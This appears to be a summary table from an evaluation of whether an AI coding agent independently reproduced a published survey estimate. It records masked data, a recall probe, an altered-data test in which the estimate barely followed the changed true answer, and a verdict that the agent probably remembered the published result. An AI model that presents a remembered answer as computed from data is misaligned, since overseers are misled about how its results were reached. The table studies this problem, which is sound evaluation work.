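| Material supplied | Masked survey data and codebook, no paper, no network |
| Closed-book probe | "Unknown" in 30 of 30 recall prompts; 6 of 30 forced guesses within the tolerance |
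| Log | Complete, no trace of the result |
| Altered data | Estimate moved from 0.13 to 0.10 while the correct answer moved from 0.14 to −0.05; follow-through 0.16, ten runs with each file |
| Transcript and code | Script reproduces 0.13; a reason for each choice |
| Expert's use of AI | None known; the paper predates coding agents |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs of one model, worth about 1.6 if their correlation is 0.6 |
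| Independence | "Computed a matching result from the data, but probably remembered the published one" |
| Value as confirmation | Multiplies the odds by about 1.07 (*m* = 0.91, *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1) |
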